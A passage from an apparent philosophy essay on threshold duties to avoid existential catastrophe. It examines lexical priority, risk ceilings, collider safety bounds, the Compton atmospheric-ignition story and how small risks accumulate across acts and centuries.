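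### When the threshold depends on the outcome

The equation fails if X and T are not independent. Bordley and LiCalzi illustrate this with an investor who wants a satisfactory return. A return of 5% may be enough when inflation is low and too little when it is high, so no single utility is right for a 5% return. They suggest setting a separate target for each state of the world, calculating the chance of meeting it in that state, and averaging the results.

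Humanity's threshold could behave in the same way. If ruin means losing most of what was possible, the threshold is higher in a universe that offers more. Suppose that the threshold is 20 or 60 with equal chance, and that a policy leads to an outcome of 30 or 70 with equal chance. If the threshold and the outcome are independent, the policy has a 75% chance of reaching the threshold. The chance rises to 100% if the high outcome always comes with the high threshold, and falls to 50% if the high outcome always comes with the low threshold. The government therefore has to know how the outcome and the threshold vary together.

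The government may also have to combine the views of people who disagree. Bordley and LiCalzi distinguish a group with a shared target, whose members disagree about what would meet it, from a group whose members each have their own target. Suppose one adviser is sure that humanity's threshold is 10 and another is sure that it is 50. If they are answering the same question, the government could average their views, and a future worth 30 would have a 50% chance of being good enough. If the government had to satisfy both advisers' standards, the threshold would be 50.

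### Stefánsson's trilemma

These calculations assume that a correct threshold exists. Stefánsson considers giving lexical priority to a precise threshold and to a vague one, and finds problems with both.

His example is a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose 1,000 additional patients needing intensive care would count as a catastrophe. The public health experts agree that there would be at most 999 without a lockdown. The economic gain from staying open seems to outweigh that harm, so the government is about to decide against a lockdown. Then a fringe expert predicts 1,000. Everyone agrees that he is the least trustworthy of the experts, but he might be right. Under the lexical utility model, no economic gain could now justify staying open.

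The government was willing to risk 999 patients for a large enough gain, but may not take the slightest risk of 1,000 for any gain. This would make a difference of one patient enormously important, when from society's point of view it is trivial.

A defender might answer that 1,000 is special because hospitals can treat only 999 patients, so one more would force doctors to choose whom to save. Stefánsson accepts that this choice would be tragic, but he doubts that it could justify treating the two risks so differently, because only one patient would go without care and each patient's average chance of being that person would be 1 in 1,000. Making each further patient count for more than the last, until the badness becomes infinite at 1,000, would not help either, because the final patient would still make an infinite difference.

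Sufficientarians, too, face the complaint that their threshold is arbitrary. *What is Wrong with Sufficiency?* (2019) replies that a theory need only identify a range in which a plausible threshold could lie. That reasonably answers someone who asks why the number is 1,000 rather than 1,001. It does not answer Stefánsson's objection that one patient makes an extreme difference, because this is true wherever in the range the number falls.

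The obvious response is to make the threshold vague, but this can make the government's preferences cyclical. Suppose that 500 patients are clearly not a catastrophe, that 2,000 clearly are, and that one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. Policy 0 leads to 500 patients, and each later policy adds one patient and a further economic gain. If the gains are large enough, the government should prefer policy 1 to policy 0, policy 2 to policy 1, and so on up to policy 1,500. But policy 1,500 leads to 2,000 patients, and no economic gain can outweigh a clear catastrophe, so the government should prefer policy 0 to policy 1,500. This cycle is awkward for the lexical utility model, which its defenders recommend partly because it is supposed to rank options consistently.

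To break the circle, a defender could say that somewhere in the series it becomes indeterminate whether the next policy is better. The government then needs to know what it may do in that case. If it may choose either policy, it can still go round the circle. If what it may do is also indeterminate, the same question arises again. If it may choose neither and has no other options, nothing is permitted, which Stefánsson calls paralysis.

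The trilemma is therefore that a trivial difference in outcome makes an extreme difference in value, or choices can run in a circle, or the agent has no permissible option. Stefánsson concedes that his examples are unrealistic, since nobody can predict patient numbers so exactly. But the argument for minimising risk without limit works only if lexical priority is strictly correct, not just a useful approximation, so the trilemma is a problem for it even if such cases are rare in practice.

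### Two attempts to escape

The government could treat the vague threshold as if it were an unknown one. If it gave every number from 501 to 2,000 an equal chance of being the threshold, each additional patient in that range would add 1 in 1,500 to the probability of catastrophe. No patient would add more risk than another, and the policies would have a consistent ranking. With lexical priority, however, no economic gain could justify even one additional patient in that range, so the extreme difference would occur 1,500 times instead of once. With a finite weight W, each additional patient would add an expected loss of W/1,500 units, which the government could compare with the economic gain. That would avoid the trilemma, but only by giving up premise 1.

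It could also leave some of the policies unranked. *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability* replaces the single sufficiency level with an interval of levels, which leaves some comparisons incomplete. A natural way to apply this to threshold duties is to call one option better only if it is better for every threshold in the interval. If the interval runs from 30 to 50, neither option is better overall in the earlier choice between 45 for certain and an equal chance of 39 or 100. The certain option is better for a threshold of 40, and the gamble is better for a threshold of 50.

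In the intensive-care series, each policy is better than the one before it for every threshold except one, so no two neighbouring policies are ranked. Policy 0 is still better than policy 1,500, since only policy 1,500 is catastrophic for every threshold, but the policies no longer form a circle in which each is better than the one before. However, if the government may choose freely between unranked policies, it may move one patient at a time from policy 0 to a policy that is definitely worse. To avoid this, it would have to remember where it started and stop before reaching such a policy.

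Martin Peterson argued that no version of the precautionary principle can serve as a coherent decision rule if the rule must meet some seemingly modest requirements. Some defenders reply that his results do not cover cases where probabilities are deeply uncertain or values cannot be compared. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* generalises the results to both kinds of case, so leaving options unranked is unlikely to rescue the principle by itself.

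### Whether extinction is all-or-nothing

The number of intensive-care patients is a matter of degree, but Stefánsson allows that extinction may be all-or-nothing, like a climatic tipping point or the collapse of an ecosystem. Humanity going extinct may differ in kind from humanity almost going extinct. If so, a threshold at extinction is not an arbitrary point on a scale, and this version of the trilemma does not apply.

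He also records a referee's doubt that the harm of extinction is all-or-nothing, since it might depend on how many people ever live. An early extinction would then be worse than a later one by some number of lives, so the harm would come in degrees. Stefánsson says this raises the question of whether any catastrophe is all-or-nothing, and grants the point about extinction only for the sake of argument.

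The doubt is most convincing to people who think extinction is bad because it prevents future lives. Someone who values humanity's continued existence for its own sake could reply that only the last survivors' deaths end humanity. But the duty can forbid only premature extinction, and "premature" is vague. Extinction next year is clearly premature, while extinction when the last stars burn out is not. A series of policies that each brought extinction forward by a year in exchange for a large benefit would have the same structure as the intensive-care series.

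If the duty covered only extinction within a fixed period, such as the next thousand years, the threshold would be precise. But the duty would then treat extinction on the last day of that period as incomparably worse than extinction a day later. It would also no longer cover permanent dictatorships or civilisations that never recover.

Even if the line around extinction is sharp, a second version of the trilemma arises about probabilities. Before the physics laboratory CERN first ran the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN replied in its safety review that nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, but that no one could be absolutely certain the critics were wrong. If the critics' arguments raised the probability of extinction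 at all, CERN had to abandon the experiment under the lexical model, whatever its benefits.

Even if humanity might also go extinct without the collider, a tiny difference between the probabilities of extinction with and without it would still be decisive. Stefánsson suspects that the model's defenders would accept this result.

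## Ceilings on acceptable risk

The natural reply to the lexical model's verdict on the Large Hadron Collider is that the risk was small enough to accept. A risk ceiling turns this reply into a rule that permits any option whose probability of catastrophe is at or below a chosen level. The agent may then choose among the permitted options on other grounds. Huemer's risk threshold is a rule of this kind. It is inconsistent with premise 4, because once the risk is at or below the ceiling, reducing it further does not satisfy the duty better.

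### Safety first in economics

Economists have long compared ceilings with minimisation. An investor or a farmer often has a level of wealth or income below which something drastic happens, such as bankruptcy. Call this disaster level d, and let R be the uncertain return on an option. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that an investor should

minimise P(R < d).

This is the minimisation rule with money in place of humanity's prospects. Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, proposed that the investor should instead

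maximise E(R), subject to P(R < d) ≤ α,

where E(R) is the expected return and α is the greatest chance of disaster that the investor will accept.

Suppose one fund returns 4% on average and has a 2.3% chance of losing money, while another returns 10% on average and has a 4.8% chance of losing money. If any loss counts as a disaster, Roy's rule selects the first fund, and Telser's rule with a 5% limit selects the second.

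If Telser's rule is applied to humanity's prospects instead of money, the government must rule out every policy whose risk exceeds the ceiling, then choose the remaining policy with the greatest other benefits.

| Ceiling | Policies permitted | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | A, B, C, D | A |
| 1% | B, C, D | B |
| 0.5% | C, D | C |
| 0.45% | D | D |
| 0.1% | None | None |

With a ceiling of 1%, the government may keep policy B and its 95 units of other benefits. It need not move to C, to total surveillance, or to any slightly safer policy its advisers discover.

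### What happens at the ceiling

A ceiling removes lexical priority below the line but keeps it at the line. If new evidence raised B's risk from 1% to 1.01%, the government would have to abandon B for C, even if B's other benefits were worth a million units.

Arzac (1974) points out in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* that a fixed ceiling therefore violates two axioms of expected utility theory. The first is continuity, which the lexical utility model also violates. The second is independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse their ranking. Suppose the government tosses a coin. On tails it adopts a policy with no risk and no benefits, and on heads it adopts either A or B. The coin toss halves each policy's risk and benefits, so the plan with A has a risk of 1% and average benefits of 50, while the plan with B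 has a risk of 0.5% and average benefits of 47.5. Under a 1% ceiling both plans are acceptable, and the government should prefer the one with A. But without the coin toss it must prefer B, because A's 2% risk exceeds the ceiling.

Arzac also shows that a ceiling can select an option that no consistent weighing of risk against return would select. If the government's list also included a policy with a risk of 1.5% and other benefits of 96, the government should choose it under a 1.5% ceiling, since it offers one unit more than B. But if catastrophe has a finite weight W, as Huemer recommends, A beats the new policy whenever W is below 800, and B beats it whenever W is above 200, so the new policy never comes first.

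Arzac advises investors to find the best option under each possible ceiling, then choose among those options by weighing risk against return. An investor who cares only about expected wealth and the chance of ruin, and who accepts the axioms, must act as if ruin carried a fixed penalty, which plays the same role as Huemer's W. Among the original four policies, a 1% ceiling gives the same choice as any W between 500 and 7,000. With a different list of policies, the same ceiling could correspond to quite different values of W.

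These objections will not persuade someone who already rejects continuity to defend lexical priority. But anyone who adopts a ceiling to avoid the lexical rule's extreme verdicts should still expect an extreme verdict when one option's risk is just below the ceiling and another's is just above it.

### When no option is safe enough

A ceiling of 0.1% rules out all four policies. Agricultural economists met the same difficulty when they studied poor farmers, for whom every way of growing rice carries a serious chance of ruin. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, sets the disaster level at the income a family needs to keep its farm going. A family that falls below it might have to sell the water buffalo that ploughs its land, and might then lose the land. If every technique is too risky, a family can't use Telser's rule to choose among them.

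Roumasset's solution, which he calls lexicographic safety first, gives each technique i a pair of scores,

(1 − max[α, Fᵢ(d)], Eᵢ),

where Fᵢ(d) is the probability that profits fall below d, and Eᵢ is expected profit. The farmer ranks techniques by the first score and uses the second to break ties. Every technique with a risk at or below α gets the same first score, so expected profit decides among them. If all the techniques are riskier than α, the farmer chooses the least risky.

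This is the two-number model, except that reductions in risk below α no longer count. For the four policies and a ceiling of 1%, the first scores are 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. B, C and D tie, and B ranks highest because of its other benefits. With a ceiling of 0.1%, the first scores are 0.98, 0.99, 0.995 and 0.9955, so the government must choose D, or the fifth policy if its advisers find it. The minimisation rule again applies in full until some policy brings the risk down to 0.1%.

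Other fallbacks avoid this result but have their own problems. One is value-at-risk, a measure that engineers and financiers often use. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) defines it as the largest utility that an action attains with probability at least 1 − α. If α is 1%, policy B scores 95 and A scores the value of a catastrophe, because A's chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%. If α is 0.1%, all four policies score the value of a catastrophe, so the government may choose any of them, including A, the riskiest.

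The government could also fall back on weighing when no policy meets the ceiling. With a W of 10,000, it would then choose C, which scores 10. But suppose its advisers find a policy with a risk of exactly 0.1% and no other benefits. This policy scores −10, but the government must adopt it instead of C because it meets the ceiling. By its own weighing, the government would have done better if nobody had found the policy.

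D'Alessandro raises a related problem for anyone who tries to make an AI safe by adding absolute prohibitions to its moral principles. A rule that permits an act only if it is sufficiently likely to be safe gives the AI no reason to prefer the less harmful of two prohibited acts. If the AI has to choose between causing a thousand deaths and human extinction, it must be able to choose the thousand deaths. Roumasset's fallback would not help, because both acts are certain to cause serious harm and so get the same first score. The AI needs to rank breaches by how bad they are as well as how likely they are.

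D'Alessandro quotes the philosopher Barrington, who wants a theory that forbids acts with a high enough chance of breaching a duty and lets good consequences justify small enough risks. A ceiling on acceptable risk meets both requirements. But Barrington also wants agents to minimise the severity of breaches and remain sensitive to small probabilities, and a ceiling alone doesn't require either.

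### How often and how badly

A ceiling on acceptable risk limits the probability of a bad outcome but not its severity. *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* defends this feature for cases where any return below some level leaves a person with too little to survive on, since it may then be better to treat all such returns as equally risky.

The defence carries over to extinction if extinction is all-or-nothing. It is much less convincing when the threshold also covers dictatorships and futures full of misery. Suppose immediate extinction is worth 0, humanity's present prospects are worth 100, and the threshold is 10. One policy has a 1% chance of leading to a future worth −1,000, and another has a 1.1% chance of leading to a future worth 9. Both otherwise lead to the same good future. A 1% ceiling permits the first policy and forbids the second.

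The government could instead limit the expected shortfall, which is the probability of falling below the threshold multiplied by the average distance below it. The first policy's expected shortfall is 0.01 × 1,010 = 10.1 and the second's is 0.011 × 1 = 0.011. This measure sensibly ranks the second policy above the first, but using it means rejecting premise 2, because outcomes below the threshold now differ in how badly they breach the duty.

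### Total risk and added risk

Both the 1% and the 0.1% ceilings were limits on risk from all sources. Suppose that 0.4 percentage points of each policy's risk come from asteroids, volcanoes and foreign laboratories that no available policy can affect. The government then cannot bring the total down to 0.1%. A ceiling on total risk can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones only if the background risk lies below it. If Bostrom's estimate of at least 25% was right, and if no single government could do much about it, any ceiling that sounded cautious would have ruled out every policy available to a government.

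A ceiling on added risk avoids this. Above the background risk, A adds 1.6 percentage points, B adds 0.6, C adds 0.1 and D adds 0.05. A limit of 0.1 points permits C and D, and the government chooses C. If doing nothing counts as adding no risk, at least one option is always permitted.

Other people's actions also affect the government's choice differently under the two ceilings. Suppose a foreign laboratory's carelessness raises the background risk by half a percentage point. The totals become 2.5%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.95%, so a 1% ceiling on total risk now forces the government to move from B to C and lose 35 units. A ceiling on added risk does not change its choice.

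But a ceiling on added risk requires no prevention. If astronomers found an asteroid with a 10% chance of ending civilisation, the government could ignore it and still comply. Under a total ceiling of 1%, the government would have to work on deflecting the asteroid until the risk fell to 1%, and could then stop. Many people would want roughly this from a limited duty to prevent catastrophe. But the total ceiling fails to limit the duty when the government's best efforts can only bring the risk down to 2%, because the government must then fall back on choosing the least risky option, which takes all its resources.

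A ceiling on added risk needs a baseline, which raises the same difficulties as it did for the no-increase duty. Many agents who each stay below the ceiling may also together create a large risk. This ceiling therefore suits someone who rejects premise 5 and wants the duty to cover only an agent's own contribution. Someone who accepts premise 5 needs a ceiling on total risk, and has to hope that the background risk is low.

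### Where the number comes from

D'Alessandro observes that any such level will be arbitrary and open to the charge of being too high or too low. The obvious way to make it less arbitrary is to derive it from what is at stake. Suppose an act brings a benefit b and has a probability p of causing a loss L. If the act is acceptable when the expected loss is no greater than the benefit, then

p × L ≤ b, so p ≤ b/L.

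The ceiling is b/L, where b is the benefit and L is the possible loss. If the benefit is worth 100 lives and the loss would be the deaths of eight billion people, the ceiling is about one in 80 million. If the loss also includes the 10²³ people who Bostrom thought could live in our supercluster, the ceiling is about one in 10²¹. As L grows, the ceiling approaches zero, and a ceiling of zero would forbid almost everything.

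The ceiling on acceptable risk stays above zero as long as L is finite, so some chance of extinction is always low enough to accept, even for a benefit as modest as the 0.1% rise in world economic output in Stefánsson's example.

The same reasoning limits how much a precaution is worth. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) calculates the largest percentage of utility that an expected-utility maximiser may give up to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. This limit is proportional to the catastrophe's probability.

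A ceiling derived in this way rises in proportion to the act's benefit, so the government must calculate a new one for each choice. To do that, it must do the weighing that a fixed ceiling was supposed to replace. Someone who gives the duty lexical priority cannot use the formula, since they hold that no b is comparable with L.

The ceiling could instead be the level of risk that nature already imposes. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) describes how Piet Hut and Martin Rees studied the fear that a particle collider might tip space into a more stable state and destroy everything in it. They showed that foreseeable colliders were considerably less likely to do this than natural events had already been, in the part of the universe that could have affected us. A rule against adding more risk than nature does would set a limit that did not shrink as the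 stakes grew. But it would let an agent double a natural risk for a trivial benefit, and Kent thinks more study is needed on whether such comparisons are reassuring enough.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known ceiling on the risk of ending the world comes from the project to build the atomic bomb. During the war, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air and set off a reaction that would consume the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders. Compton reportedly decided that the work should stop if the chance of this exceeded three in a million, and calculations then put the chance slightly below that limit.

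The evidence for this is poor. It rests on an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, after interviewing Compton. The number is also uncertain. Kent gives three in a million, but Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place.

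The calculations could not have produced such a figure either. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the report that settled the matter at Los Alamos. According to Kent, they argued from well-established physics that a runaway reaction should not be expected, but they gave no estimate of the risk and no basis for deriving one. They did concede a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than their analysis allowed for.

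Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible. In the interview that Horgan published, Bethe said the fear stayed in Compton's mind because Compton had never seen the calculations. Bethe had once been more cautious. Time quoted him as telling the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition was "extremely unlikely". When Kent asked him about the number through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

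Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did say it. So far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck, although the article made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, that sets the ceiling at zero, which is hard to reconcile with a willingness to go ahead at slightly under three in a million. The story is therefore weak evidence that anyone on the project applied a ceiling, and no evidence that the risk was near three in a million.

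Whether the figure is acceptable as a hypothetical ceiling depends heavily on L. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. A person who believed that the bomb would shorten the war, or keep Hitler from getting one first, could easily think it justified that expected loss. If L includes 10²³ future people, the expected loss is 3 × 10¹⁷ lives, which far exceeds any wartime benefit to people then alive.

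### Bounds on collider risk

Kent's paper is about a later case in which scientists did publish numbers. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its heavy-ion collider, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists argued that this could not happen. Natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or made stars explode at an unusual rate, and the physicists also used this evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk.

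Dar and colleagues' main bound on the risk of catastrophe was 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's ten-year life, which they called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Busza and colleagues' most conservative bound was 10⁻⁵, or 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier draft, they had given bounds ten times weaker, including one of about 1 in 10,000, and said these left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the reassurances and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

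Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits, so the real risk may have been far smaller or zero. Busza and colleagues considered the theoretical arguments against strangelets sufficient by themselves. Kent criticises people for presenting the bounds as sufficient on their own, and by the b/L formula they were not clearly sufficient. If the collider's discoveries were worth 100 lives, the ceiling on acceptable risk would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, slightly below the bound that Dar and colleagues considered safe.

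Kent compared the bounds with the standards regulators apply to radiation. He calculated that, to be consistent with those standards, a risk of global catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even for someone who is very tolerant of risk and gives no weight to future generations. That is one expected death in roughly 170,000 years. The bound from Dar and colleagues, spread evenly over ten years, is two million times higher. Kent adds that there is a respectable case for a limit many orders of magnitude lower than 10⁻¹⁵ once future lives and risk aversion are taken into account.

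A ceiling of 10⁻¹⁵ makes sense only as a limit on added risk, because natural hazards alone exceed it. It is also almost impossible to show that anything complies with it. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* points out that scientists routinely dismiss a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. Suppose a safety proof for an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, and that if it does, the experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world. The risk is then 10⁻⁹, a million times the ceiling. Few scientific arguments are more reliable than that, so a laboratory that had to prove compliance could run almost no experiment that someone had suggested might cause a global catastrophe.

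Kent does not expect complete agreement on a number. He recommends that society settle acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a particular experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the result. His reasoning supports a fixed ceiling better than the b/L formula does. If the people who want to run an experiment also judge whether its risk is acceptable after it has been proposed, they may call 1 in 10,000 a comfortable margin. A limit agreed beforehand makes that harder.

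## Small risks that add up across acts and centuries

Limiting the risk of each experiment does not limit the total risk, because people can run any number of experiments. Suppose a government permits any experiment with at most a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe, and laboratories plan 1,000 experiments at that level. If the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though every experiment complies with the rule.

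### The two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in 2006 with a case that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You believe that you ought to kill deliberate attackers to save their victims, but that you must never kill someone who threatens others by accident. You cannot tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

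Suppose you may shoot a skier if the chance that he is innocent is at most 10%. If two skiers each have an independent 9% chance of being innocent, you may shoot each of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so you must not shoot both. This is the agglomeration problem, in which acts that are each permitted because their risk is small can together carry a forbidden risk. Jackson and Smith add that a good enough marksman could kill both skiers with one bullet. It would be odd to forbid that shot but allow two separate shots with the same result.

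Huemer calls the principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" rule out some easy counterexamples. A bomb-disposal expert might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red or the blue wire, but set it off by cutting both. This is consistent with the principle, because she may cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone. The skiers are not connected in this way, since shooting one does not make the other any more likely to be innocent.

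### A budget for the total

One solution is to apply the ceiling to the whole series of acts. If the 1,000 experiments may carry a total risk of at most 1%, each can carry only about 0.001% on average. An experiment that would be acceptable by itself is then unacceptable if others have already used up the 1%.

Huemer thinks this has absurd results in criminal justice. Suppose courts may run a total risk of at most 1% of punishing an innocent person, and they convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 100,000. A million convictions close to that threshold would still punish about ten innocent people on average, so the 1% limit would rule out the whole system. The standard of proof would rise with every conviction in the country if each jury had to count the risks taken by other juries. If each jury counted only its own risks, under a 5% limit, a jury that had already convicted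 someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next trial, while a new jury would need only 95%.

These objections are much weaker when every act risks the same catastrophe. A court that punishes one innocent person can still protect the next defendant, and it seems unfair for that defendant's treatment to depend on earlier trials. But humanity can be ruined only once, so a government deciding whether to approve an experiment has good reason to ask what other dangerous experiments are planned. Similarly, someone deciding whether to drive a lorry onto a weak bridge should ask what is already on it, even if other people put it there.

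It is less clear whether risks that humanity has already survived should count. After 999 safe experiments, the only risk left is the 0.1% from the last one, so the laboratory might ask that the earlier risks be ignored. But if everyone could foresee that it would ask this after each success, the plan carried a 63% risk from the start. A ceiling on total risk therefore has to cover the later acts that people can foresee, including their own.

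### Whether each victim can object separately

In a 2008 reply to Jackson and Smith, the philosophers Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argued that a ceiling avoids the skier problem if the duty is based on what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the 9% chance that he is innocent and you will kill him, but not to the 17% chance that you will kill some innocent person, because neither skier bears that risk. You may therefore shoot both, whether you use one bullet or two.

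Huemer considers a similar proposal that limits the risk an act may impose on any one person. He points out that the problem recurs when two acts endanger the same person, though he grants that this is less common than acts endangering different people. But acts that risk existential catastrophe normally endanger the same people. Each of the 1,000 experiments endangers everyone alive, so by the end every person has faced a 63% chance of dying in a catastrophe or living through one. If everyone may object to that total but not to any single experiment, the series is forbidden even though every experiment in it is permitted, as before.

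A limit on the risk to each person also doesn't depend on how many people bear that risk. Huemer imagines a soldier, Joe, who can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Joe could instead let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10%, Joe may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of living in the chosen one. The same limit would permit a 10% risk of human extinction, since that risk gives no individual more than a 10% chance of death.

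Someone who holds an impersonal duty cannot use the individualist reply, because no individual has a special claim to object. The reply works well for cases with many separate victims but badly for a duty to avoid one shared outcome.

### Judging each choice on its own

Tarsney defends a ceiling with a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one lottery ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates because both tickets have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2. It is hard to see why anyone would choose the heads ticket, whatever their attitude to risk.

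Tarsney applies this to a man with tickets to a game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise scores plus infinity and breaking one scores minus infinity. If he made no promise, painting scores 5 and the game scores 20. If the chance that he promised is 50%, painting dominates, because it is at least as likely as the game to reach any given score and only painting can reach plus infinity. If the chance is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game is more likely to score at least 20, by 51% to 49%. In this simplest case, then, the man must avoid an act that is at least 50% likely to be wrong, and this ceiling is not arbitrary because it follows from dominance.

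The ceiling falls to 40% if he also thinks there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and spoil his afternoon. Tarsney says that with enough background uncertainty about the value of the options, the ceiling can fall close to zero. But he admits that the simple version is too lenient about serious wrongs, because it would let a judge punish someone with a 49% chance of being innocent unless a stricter principle forbade it.

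The argument is even more lenient when applied to a threshold duty. It gives the man an infinitely good score for keeping his promise and an infinitely bad one for breaking it. A government that stays above the line has only avoided a breach, so it gets no infinitely good score. Suppose it can choose a safe policy worth 5, or a risky one worth 20 that might end in ruin, which scores minus infinity. Because only the risky policy can reach 20, the safe policy doesn't dominate unless the risky one is certain to end in ruin, so the simple version forbids almost nothing.

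Tarsney answers the agglomeration problem with a claim he calls Minimalism. Only single choices are assessed by their chances of good and bad results, and a combination of choices gets any moral status it has from the choices that make it up. He argues that this fits deontology, which forbids telling a lie now even to prevent yourself from telling five equally bad lies later. On this view, since you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both. He says you may also shoot both with a single bullet, because you still decide separately whether each skier dies, even if you carry out both decisions with one movement.

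But if the only available shot would hit both skiers, you have just one choice, which carries a 17% chance of killing an innocent person, so you must not fire. Tarsney accepts that it is very counterintuitive for whether you may fire to depend on whether you could also have shot them separately.

Tarsney thinks the alternatives are worse, and supports this with a series of cases. It seems permissible for someone to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. A thousand people may then each do so for different groups, although it is 99.996% likely that at least one innocent person will die. If so, one person may presumably take the same thousand risks over a lifetime, or all at once. Otherwise people would have a lifetime "moral risk budget", and someone could be forbidden to take a risk simply because they had taken more risks in the past. Tarsney thinks an absolutist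 should resist only when the thousand choices become a single choice, for example when one button is the only way to carry them all out.

In this series, the thousand acts save 10,000 people and kill about ten on average. The benefits of the thousand dangerous experiments don't outweigh the harm in this way, because one catastrophe ends the lives and projects that the other 999 were supposed to improve. Minimalism would still permit the experiments if a parliament could accept or reject each one separately, but forbid them if it had to vote on them as a package. This difference defeats the purpose of a duty to keep humanity's prospects above a line, since the chance of falling below the line is 63% either way, though it may be tolerable in a rule about how an agent should treat each person.

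### Choosing which risk to count

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, defends lexical priority by asking what the agent's theory is really concerned about. His example is an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. She gives pedestrians' lives lexical priority over passengers' satisfaction but ignores possibilities that are too improbable. The chance that pedestrians behave carelessly may be low enough to ignore on weekdays, and low enough to ignore at weekends, but too high to ignore over the whole week. Whether she should raise the limit then seems to depend on whether she considers the two periods separately or together.

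Lee-Stronach replies that she has described the possibilities in two different ways and must choose one. If she cares about who bears the risk, perhaps because more children are out at weekends, she should keep the periods separate. If the danger is spread across the whole population, as in his example of a catastrophic nuclear disaster, she may care only about the chance that it happens at all.

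Existential catastrophe fits that description. It makes no moral difference which experiment causes the ruin, so a government with a threshold duty should consider the 63% chance that some experiment does. This reply suits a single shared outcome better than the other two do, but it makes a separate ceiling for each experiment the wrong rule. The government may approve an experiment with a 0.1% risk only if the total risk, including that from experiments likely to follow, is acceptable.

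Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that the difficulty is general. In his example, a society can improve its future happiness by running a small risk each week of causing a child to live in torture. A theory that forbids any act above a fixed level of risk, whatever the alternatives, cannot do all of the following: permit some risks, forbid some risks that fall short of certainty, apply to every act, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. This is because enough permitted acts add up to the equivalent of a forbidden one.

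Two of the rules he considers avoid the contradiction. One is lexical ranking, which for a threshold duty is the minimisation rule. The other caps the total weight of ordinary goods when they compete with a duty. If ruin counts as a loss of 1,000 units and all other benefits together can never count for more than 900, nothing justifies certain ruin, but a benefit that counts for 10 units can justify a risk of up to 1%. This second rule is close to Huemer's finite weight and also gives up lexical priority once risk is involved.

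### Survival over many centuries

The same arithmetic applies when people take risks one after another over long periods. If every century carries a 1% risk of existential catastrophe, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 1 in 23,000. As the number of centuries grows, the chance of survival tends to zero.

Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the risks in successive centuries, each assuming that humanity has survived until then. The chance of surviving n centuries is

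(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

If S is the sum of the risks in each century, humanity's chance of surviving them all is at most e^(−S) and at least 1 − S. If the sum grows without limit, this chance falls to zero. If the sum is finite, and no century is certain to bring catastrophe, some chance of lasting survival remains. For example, risks that start at 1% and halve every century add up to 2%, so humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving them all.

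| Risk in each century | Chance of surviving 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | All centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Always 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, then 1/2 of 1%, then 1/3 of 1%, and so on | 95% | 93% | 0 |
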